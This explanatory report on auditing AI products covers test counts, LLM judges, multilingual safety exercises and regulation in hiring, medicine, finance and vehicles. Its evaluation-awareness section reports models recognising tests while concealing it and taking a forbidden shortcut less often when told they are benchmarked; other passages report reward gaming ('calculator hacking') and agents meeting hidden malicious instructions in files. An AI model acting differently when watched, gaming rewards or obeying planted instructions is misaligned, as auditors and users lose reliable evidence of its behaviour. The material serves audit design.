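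Identity tests are cheap enough to run on every public host. Each test takes a few minutes of computing and 16 cents in request fees, so testing 500 endpoints a month would cost about $80 in fees. Auditors can't run these tests remotely if a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own servers with no public endpoint. In that case, an auditor has to visit, compute the fingerprint of the file on the machine and compare it with the one the developer published.

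## Testing behaviour: how many tests, and under what conditions

An auditor who knows which model is running still has to decide how much to test it. One possible criterion for Larkfield's health assistant was that no more than 1 in 1,000 answers may deny or dodge the fact that it is an AI. If the auditor asks the assistant 100 times whether it is an AI and gets 100 honest answers, that is very little evidence that it meets this limit. An assistant that gave a dishonest or evasive answer once in every 50 times, on average, would still have a 13% chance of passing the same test (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

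### What a clean result shows

If a product breaks a rule at a rate *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest rate that could plausibly have produced a clean result. By convention, this is the rate that would give a clean result 5% of the time, so the auditor solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small rates the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean tests therefore put the upper limit at about 3%, thirty times what the criterion allows.

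| Violation rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The same formula works for records. Larkfield claims it deletes CVs after ninety days. If the auditor picks 59 expired CVs at random and finds that Larkfield deleted every one on time, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the company misses the deadline less than 5% of the time. If Larkfield has handled 100,000 CVs, it could still have deleted almost 5,000 of them late. When there are few records, like the 48 model versions in Larkfield's server logs, the auditor should check them all.

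If each of Larkfield's twelve combinations of version, use and jurisdiction had a limit of 1 in 1,000, testing them separately would take 12 × 2,995 = 35,940 tests. English tests can be used for both Illinois and New York City if the criteria match, which leaves eight sets and 23,960 tests. A model can answer that many prompts quickly, but somebody has to write them and judge the answers.

Making twelve findings also raises the chance that at least one is wrong. If every combination had a violation rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). An auditor who wants 95% confidence that all twelve findings are correct can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of findings. Each combination then needs 5,478 clean tests, or 65,736 in total. The correction isn't necessary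 if the auditor issues a single certificate, and only when every combination passes, because a combination with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would still have at most a 5% chance of passing.

Requiring zero violations can fail good products. A product with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a violation, but only about a 3% chance of passing twelve such sets. The auditor can instead allow a few violations and run more tests. One violation in about 4,740 tests, or two in about 6,290, supports the same limit of 1 in 1,000. The auditor must set the number of tests and allowed violations beforehand, because adding tests after each failure until the total looks acceptable would let bad products pass more than 5% of the time.

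Limits on bias need a different calculation because the auditor is comparing two rates. Suppose interview rates for matched men and women may differ by at most two percentage points, and the CV tool decides differently for 10% of the pairs. With *n* pairs, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.96 × √(0.10/*n*). If the auditor observes no gap, 961 pairs reduce the margin to two points. If the observed gap is one point, the margin must also fall to one point, which takes about 3,840 pairs.

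### Tests that repeat one another

Writing 2,995 prompts is tedious, so an auditor might write 300 and have a language model produce ten variants of each. But a product that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the other nine too, so ten variants provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. With *m* variants of each prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the auditor needs roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many tests as with unrelated prompts. For ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 2,995 tests become about 11,080.

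*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured such correlations for leading models. The researchers, from Google, wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the prompts into 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models answered every prompt six times each. For the twelve best models, the correlation within a family was between 0.09 and 0.20. At those values, an audit using families of ten variants would need 1.8 to 2.8 times as many tests as one using unrelated prompts. Violations of a legal rule may cluster more or less than wrong answers to easy questions, so an auditor should estimate the correlation in a small pilot.

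The main finding was that accurate models were not always consistent. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required sixteen correct answers out of sixteen, from four tries at each of a family's four variants, the same models succeeded on an average of 85.8% of families. The stricter requirement also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all sixteen.

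An auditor has to decide which of these measures the criterion requires. The single-try rate predicts how many of Larkfield's users will get a bad answer today. Consistency matters more when a clinic relies on the assistant to give the same warning every time, or when two applicants with equivalent CVs expect the same decision.

Auditors can learn much more from repeating a prompt with some models than with others. Given the same prompt four times, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a mixture of right and wrong answers only about 0.4% of the time. It was nearly always right all four times or wrong all four times, so an auditor would learn almost nothing by asking again. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, gave mixed answers about 31% of the time, so trying each prompt only once would have hidden much of its unreliability.

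The researchers kept only prompts that some model had already got wrong, so none of these percentages is an error rate for ordinary use. The 3/*n* limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor sampled. If the auditor of the health assistant writes 2,995 polite, complete questions, the result is little evidence of how the assistant responds to users who misspell their symptoms and leave half of them out. The auditor's own sense of what is difficult is also a poor guide to where models fail. Across 19 categories of task, Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do worse where people did better (a correlation of −0.64). Auditors can write better prompts by starting from what users say. RealityTest, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in June 2026, bases its questions on how real users ask whether a system is an AI. It tests whether the system admits to being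 one, in five languages and in both text and speech.

### When a language model marks the answers

Few auditors can pay people to read 36,000 answers, so a language model often decides which ones break the rule. Two numbers describe how well such a judge works. Sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers it leaves alone. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 2% of 10,000 answers. The true violation rate is then about 1.1%, as this breakdown shows:

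| | Violations | Acceptable answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 101 | 99 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 9,789 | 9,800 |
| Total | 112 | 9,888 | 10,000 |

Almost half the flags are false alarms. The general correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, is in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

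In this example, the estimated true rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 1.1%. The result depends heavily on the specificity. At 98% instead of 99%, the same 200 flags would give an estimated true rate of zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the auditor is then dividing by a number close to zero.

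The auditor also has to estimate both figures by comparing the judge with people, usually on a small sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made a similar point, and checked it against 164 pairs with known answers. The model identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and correctly rejected 91 of the other 94 (96.8%). It did well, but three errors in 94 are consistent with a false alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%. An auditor could not use it alone to test a limit of 1 in 1,000, because false alarms would far outnumber the violations.

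For such strict limits, people should check every flagged answer. This removes the false alarms, apart from the checkers' own mistakes, but doesn't find the violations the judge missed. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and people check its flags and find no real violations, the auditor needs 3,328 tests instead of 2,995 to support the same limit. With a sensitivity of 20%, the auditor needs 14,978.

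A sensitivity that low is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. The paper notes that when such a judge flags nothing, nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate without independent human checks. AISI measured its own monitor for models that cheat in tests against cheating that people had found by hand, and it also treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. An auditor can measure a judge's sensitivity by planting known violations, as with AI summaries of confidential files.

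### Carrying results over to other models, languages and uses

The auditor could skip thousands of tests if a result for one version of Larkfield's model also held for the next. Results can carry over when nothing relevant changes, as with the English tests for Illinois and New York City. Once the model, its settings or its users change, the auditor needs some evidence that the change doesn't affect the results.

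A short comparison of the old and new versions can't provide that evidence when the limit is strict. Suppose the auditor sends the same 299 prompts to both and finds no violations in either. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the versions differ on fewer than 1% of prompts, but a difference of even 0.5% would put the new version well over a limit of 1 in 1,000. Ruling that out takes about as many tests as auditing the new version from scratch. Short comparisons are still useful for loose limits and for spotting large changes early.

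An auditor also cannot assume that a larger or more expensive model from the same company is at least as reliable. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon was fully consistent on 85.8% of families and its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 80.5%. Results also depend on a model's settings. When the researchers reduced the effort Carbon put into reasoning, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual tasks fell by only about three points. If Larkfield lowered that setting after the audit to save money, the test results might no longer apply.

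Test questions carry over from one model to another better than results do. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and failures in other families were also often concentrated on a single prompt. A question that exposed a fault in Larkfield's old version is therefore worth putting to the new one, unless the company has trained the new version on it.

The best evidence on languages comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes that runs joint tests. One exercise dates from February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how it worked:

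1. The institutes took 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to talk a model out of its rules.
2. They translated them into nine languages, from French and Japanese to Kiswahili and Telugu, and had native speakers check the translations.
3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
4. A third model judged the answers, and people then judged them again. Where they disagreed, the human judgement counted.

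Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. The gap also appeared in widely spoken languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The results come from one run per language on models that are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. But even a much smaller gap would matter to an auditor with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

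A later exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The network published the results on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The UK institute led the half on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In Singapore's half, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious. In others the request was harmless, but either a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the request was so vague that the agent could easily send private data to the wrong person.

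Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that the larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The larger model did better in English than in other languages, but the smaller one didn't, so an auditor can't assume that a language gap measured on one model holds for another. With 156 tasks, each pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little. The low scores don't reflect only unsafe behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete one. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong in execution.

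Both models scored far lower than the models in the conversational exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but Seah and colleagues think it points to greater safety problems when models act as agents. If Larkfield let its health assistant book appointments, the old tests of its answers would not cover how it handles bookings. Results from one kind of input may also not hold for another. The nine best models in Kelly and colleagues' study were fully consistent on 83% to 97% of text-only families, but on only 64% to 89% of families with pictures. An assistant that starts accepting photographs of rashes therefore needs new tests.

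A judge's error rate in one language is also a poor guide to its error rate in another. In the agent exercise, one judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was usually greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were mostly too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the annotators. Some mistakes were serious, as when judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Neither exercise included German, so Larkfield's auditor would have to check a judge against German speakers before relying on it in Germany.

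### Models that recognise a test

All the calculations so far assume that a model behaves in tests as it does with real users. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make that assumption false even if the company is honest. Some agents in the international exercise noticed that their surroundings were fake. One was told to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. It did so, and remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly.

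Newer models often recognise tests but may not say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's report on the model). Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model can therefore mention tests less often without recognising fewer of them. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning a test in 16% of samples, against 43% for an earlier model. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or mentioned fewer of those it recognised.

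Monitoring models in use may not make up for unreliable tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's tests of unreleased models indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. The technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

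Evaluation awareness can badly distort a result. Suppose the health assistant recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but breaks the rule in 1% of unrecognised tests and real conversations. Its violation rate in testing would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. It would have a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a violation, although its real rate is ten times the limit. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure its behaviour in recognisable tests more precisely.

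That example is a worst case, and researchers disagree about how much awareness changes behaviour in practice. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied noticeably more or less often when they thought they were being observed, and another which found that models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on what they did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

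Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between test and real-work results was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

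A small experiment on a newer model found a change in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

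An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction for test awareness, because its effect varies in size and direction. Developers could help by measuring the effect on each model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to something it chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

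Auditors can at least find out how recognisable their own tests are. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that asks models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. If a model picks out Larkfield's test prompts easily, the auditor can rewrite them, or give an agent's simulated tools the quirks of real ones. These changes may not work on a model that has learned to hide what it recognises, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding it. Sometimes the right response is to give no verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would not be reliable.

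### Replaying real conversations

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Real conversations offer a way to do this before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with one OpenAI model, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the next model write the reply. An automated judge counted the replies that broke a rule. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same judge to its real conversations to check how accurately the test had predicted its behaviour.

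The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Software removed identifying details before the conversations were used. In the replays, the new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would give.

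Forecasts of the exact rate were less accurate. Most fell within a factor of two to five of the truth, and for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training rewards. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. An auditor with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed the model before release and failed it afterwards. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix.

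For Larkfield, replays would suit the health assistant better than the CV tool. The assistant has many conversations to replay, and the auditor could run them on Larkfield's own machines so that no patient's words leave the company. Removing identifying details is harder with CVs, because names, schools and dates can reveal an applicant's sex, race or age, and a bias test needs that information. OpenAI's study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and most recruiters would use a CV tool in those ways. For both tools, the auditor should draw the sample from the full server logs, because Larkfield could otherwise leave out unfavourable conversations.

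Outsiders without access to a company's logs can use public collections of conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried one, WildChat, and found that forecasts based on it were weaker but still informative. But a public collection of general chat would contain few conversations like those of Larkfield's patients.

Samples of real conversations are likely to miss rare dangers. If one conversation in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, a random sample of 2,995 has only about a 3% chance of including such a request. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors still need invented scenarios and expert attackers to find rare dangers and new problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise lists replays alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, each with its own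 weaknesses.

Unlike invented scenarios, however, replays make it possible to hold an auditor to account. Before release, the auditor could record a forecast, such as that the model will deny being an AI in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies, and check it a month later against a fresh random sample of real conversations. If the forecast was badly wrong, Larkfield's customers would know to trust the next one less.

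## How audits differ between hiring, medicine, finance and vehicles

Each regulated field accepts different evidence and assigns the checking to different people. New York City normally requires figures from real applicants, so testing Larkfield's CV tool on thousands of matched applications could still leave an auditor without the necessary evidence. Employers in the city hire an auditor, medical devices often need approval before sale, and banks mostly validate their own models under government supervision. For cars, Europe requires outside approval, while the United States lets makers certify their own vehicles.

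### Hiring: New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. An independent auditor must check the tool every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These duties fall on the employers that use Larkfield's CV tool, not on Larkfield, though Larkfield may arrange the audit and supply the data.

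The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a direct financial interest in either. The employer can still pay for the audit.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.75 has still met its duty to audit and publish. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the posted figure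 could help someone who sues under them.

The auditor has to calculate ratios for sex, for race and for combinations of the two, because the combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader groups. In DCWP's worked example, women have a ratio of 0.979 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women who applied. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group this small (under 2% of the data) but must explain why and still publish the group's numbers.

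When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss bias near the top of the list. Suppose the CV tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, women get interviews at a third of the rate of men.

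An auditor can use invented test data only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. Employers may pool their data, which gives the auditor a larger sample but can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. If other employers add 900 men and 900 women, with half of each selected, the pooled ratio is 0.96, and the first employer can post that figure as its own audit result.

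### Why so few audits are visible

The law covers only employers that use the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions. For example, it covers an employer that gives the CV tool's score 40% of the weight, and a work sample and references 30% each. If the employer changed these weights, which outsiders can't see, to 32%, 34% and 34%, the law probably wouldn't cover it, even though the tool and the applicants were the same.

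For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

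The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that their tool was outside the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

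Employers may also withhold bad results. In a related study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That could help explain why only 9 of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier count, because a full audit can report more than twenty ratios and needs only one low ratio to be included in the 53%. Some audits were of little use regardless of their ratios. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data, and in some cases the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator.

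Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 women and the same share of men, but another 100 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 100 were women the tool rejected, its selection rate for women would be 80 ÷ 300, or about 27%, and the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that under worst-case assumptions like this, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

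The city did little to find such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

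Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore left out employers that had published nothing, where the most serious violations may be. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.)

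Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner who is interested in algorithmic decisions. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could reveal how much weight an employer gives its tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Federal changes could complicate the city's audits. Auditors use the sex and race categories on a workforce form that employers file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which proposed abolishing the form in July 2026 (EEOC, 2026). The National Law Review reported that the commission also planned to rescind parts of the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November. Neither change would affect how auditors calculate the impact ratio, because the city's own rule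 defines it, but the city might need its own list of categories.

### Medicine: approval before sale and planned updates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The notified body examines the maker's quality management, its technical documentation and the clinical evidence that the device works for its intended patients. It then returns at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening several of the regulation's requirements.

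If Larkfield sold its health assistant as a way to find out what condition a user might have, it would probably need this approval in Germany. A high score on medical questions would be weak clinical evidence because Bean and colleagues found that people using a model can do much worse than the model does alone. Larkfield would need evidence from tests in which people like its users describe symptoms in their own words.

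In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices itself. Accredited private reviewers can do the initial assessment of some lower-risk devices, but the FDA makes the final decision. Many manufacturers only have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is quicker than a full review, and new products often reach patients without a new clinical trial as a result.

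Software changes more often than most devices, so since 2022 US law has let the FDA approve some updates in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. For example, Larkfield might plan to retrain a tool that recognises rashes every three months and release each version only if it detects at least 90% of dangerous rashes in a fixed set of test images. Once the FDA had authorised the plan, Larkfield could release versions that met it without a new application, but would still need one to make the tool diagnose something else. An auditor can check this much like any other control, by comparing each release and its test results with the plan.

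After release, makers in both markets must report serious harm that their devices may have caused, and regulators can order them to correct or withdraw a product. These reports depend on somebody connecting the harm with the device. If the health assistant wrongly reassured a user, the user might never learn that its advice had delayed treatment.

Utah is trying a more gradual approach to AI that prescribes drugs. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

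- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
- After the 500th patient, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The biggest change comes after the 100th patient, when physicians can no longer stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If a prescribing error occurred in 1 in 1,000 cases, the first 500 would have about a 61% chance of containing none. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm. For a riskier drug, a regulator should base each stage on results as well as the number of patients, for instance by keeping full review until physicians had reviewed 1,000 prescriptions in a row without correcting a dangerous one.

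### Banks and insurers

Banks use validators to check the models they rely on for decisions such as lending. Validators should be independent of the people who built a model, but they can work for the same bank, so validation isn't necessarily a third-party audit. Government supervisors can then examine how the bank manages its models. The main US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other regulators on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. It divides validation into three parts:

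- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, data and assumptions make sense for the model's purpose.
- **Outcomes analysis:** whether the model's predictions match what later happens.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Banks have an advantage over employers in outcomes analysis because they eventually learn which borrowers repay. If a model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 400 borrowers default, the bank knows the model badly underestimated the risk. But the bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so a model could reject good borrowers from one group for years without this comparison showing it.

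The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. Many AI audits would benefit from the same requirement. An outside expert who finds a fault in Larkfield's model but can't get anyone to fix it has expertise and independence but lacks influence.

Under the guidance, banks should validate models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code and training data secret. A bank can run a purchased model on its own past loans and compare the predictions with what happened. It should also consider further analysis before using a model outside its original purpose.

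But the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call new and fast-changing. If a bank used Larkfield's language model to assess loan applications, the bank would have to decide for itself which controls were appropriate. The guidance also isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

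US insurance regulators have started asking insurers about their use of AI. The states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to an NAIC meeting summary (2026), a pilot of its "AI Systems Evaluation Tool", a set of questions for insurers, officially began in March. June slides from the NAIC (2026) show that states use the tool when they examine insurers' finances and treatment of customers, and that they ask further questions of companies whose AI use needs a closer look.

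Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, took part in the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' pilot, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. The pilot was due to end in September, and wider adoption was possible at the association's autumn meeting. States planned to use their examination powers to keep the answers confidential, and some could make participation compulsory.

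In August the association renamed the tool the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement". PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that it is not a certification, a rating or a new law. An insurer that answers every question well gets no certificate to show its customers. The regulator can learn things that a New York job applicant never could, but the public has to trust the regulator to act on them.

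### Vehicles: outside approval or the maker's word

A carmaker in the EU needs type approval, in which a national authority approves a design before the maker can sell cars built to it. A technical service, often a private testing company that the maker pays, tests examples of the car. The authority then decides whether to approve the design, and later checks that the cars leaving the factory match it. Type approval depends on the quality of its tests, and Volkswagen's rigged diesel cars passed them.

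American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't approve cars before sale, but it buys some to test, investigates defects and can order recalls. The federal standards have mostly covered equipment and crash protection, not how well software drives. This lets carmakers introduce new technology sooner, but regulators may discover a driving fault only after cars with it are on the road.

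The American system therefore depends heavily on honest reports after release. Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The company's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

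Neither a technical service nor a regulator can prove by test driving alone that an automated car is as safe as a human driver. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a car would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. Any large change to the software could mean starting the test again.

International vehicle rules combine driving tests with other evidence. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and requires an assessment of the maker's safety analysis as well as tests on tracks and roads. UN Regulation 156 requires makers to track software updates and seek a new or extended approval if an update affects what the authority approved.

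In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft global rules for automated driving and sent them to its parent body for a vote scheduled for June. The rules come in two versions, one for countries with type approval and one for those with self-certification. Both require a maker to manage safety throughout the system's life, to present a "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), and to monitor and report on its cars in use. Simulations can support the safety case, but the maker must show that they match real driving closely enough.

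### When a general assistant enters a regulated field

These rules are easiest to apply when a company sells a product for a known purpose. Suppose Larkfield also offered its model as a general chat assistant. A recruiter could paste in 200 CVs and ask for the best ten, a doctor could ask about a dose, and a loan officer could ask whether an applicant seemed reliable. Larkfield might not have intended any of these uses, and an auditor who examined only the products it advertised would miss them.

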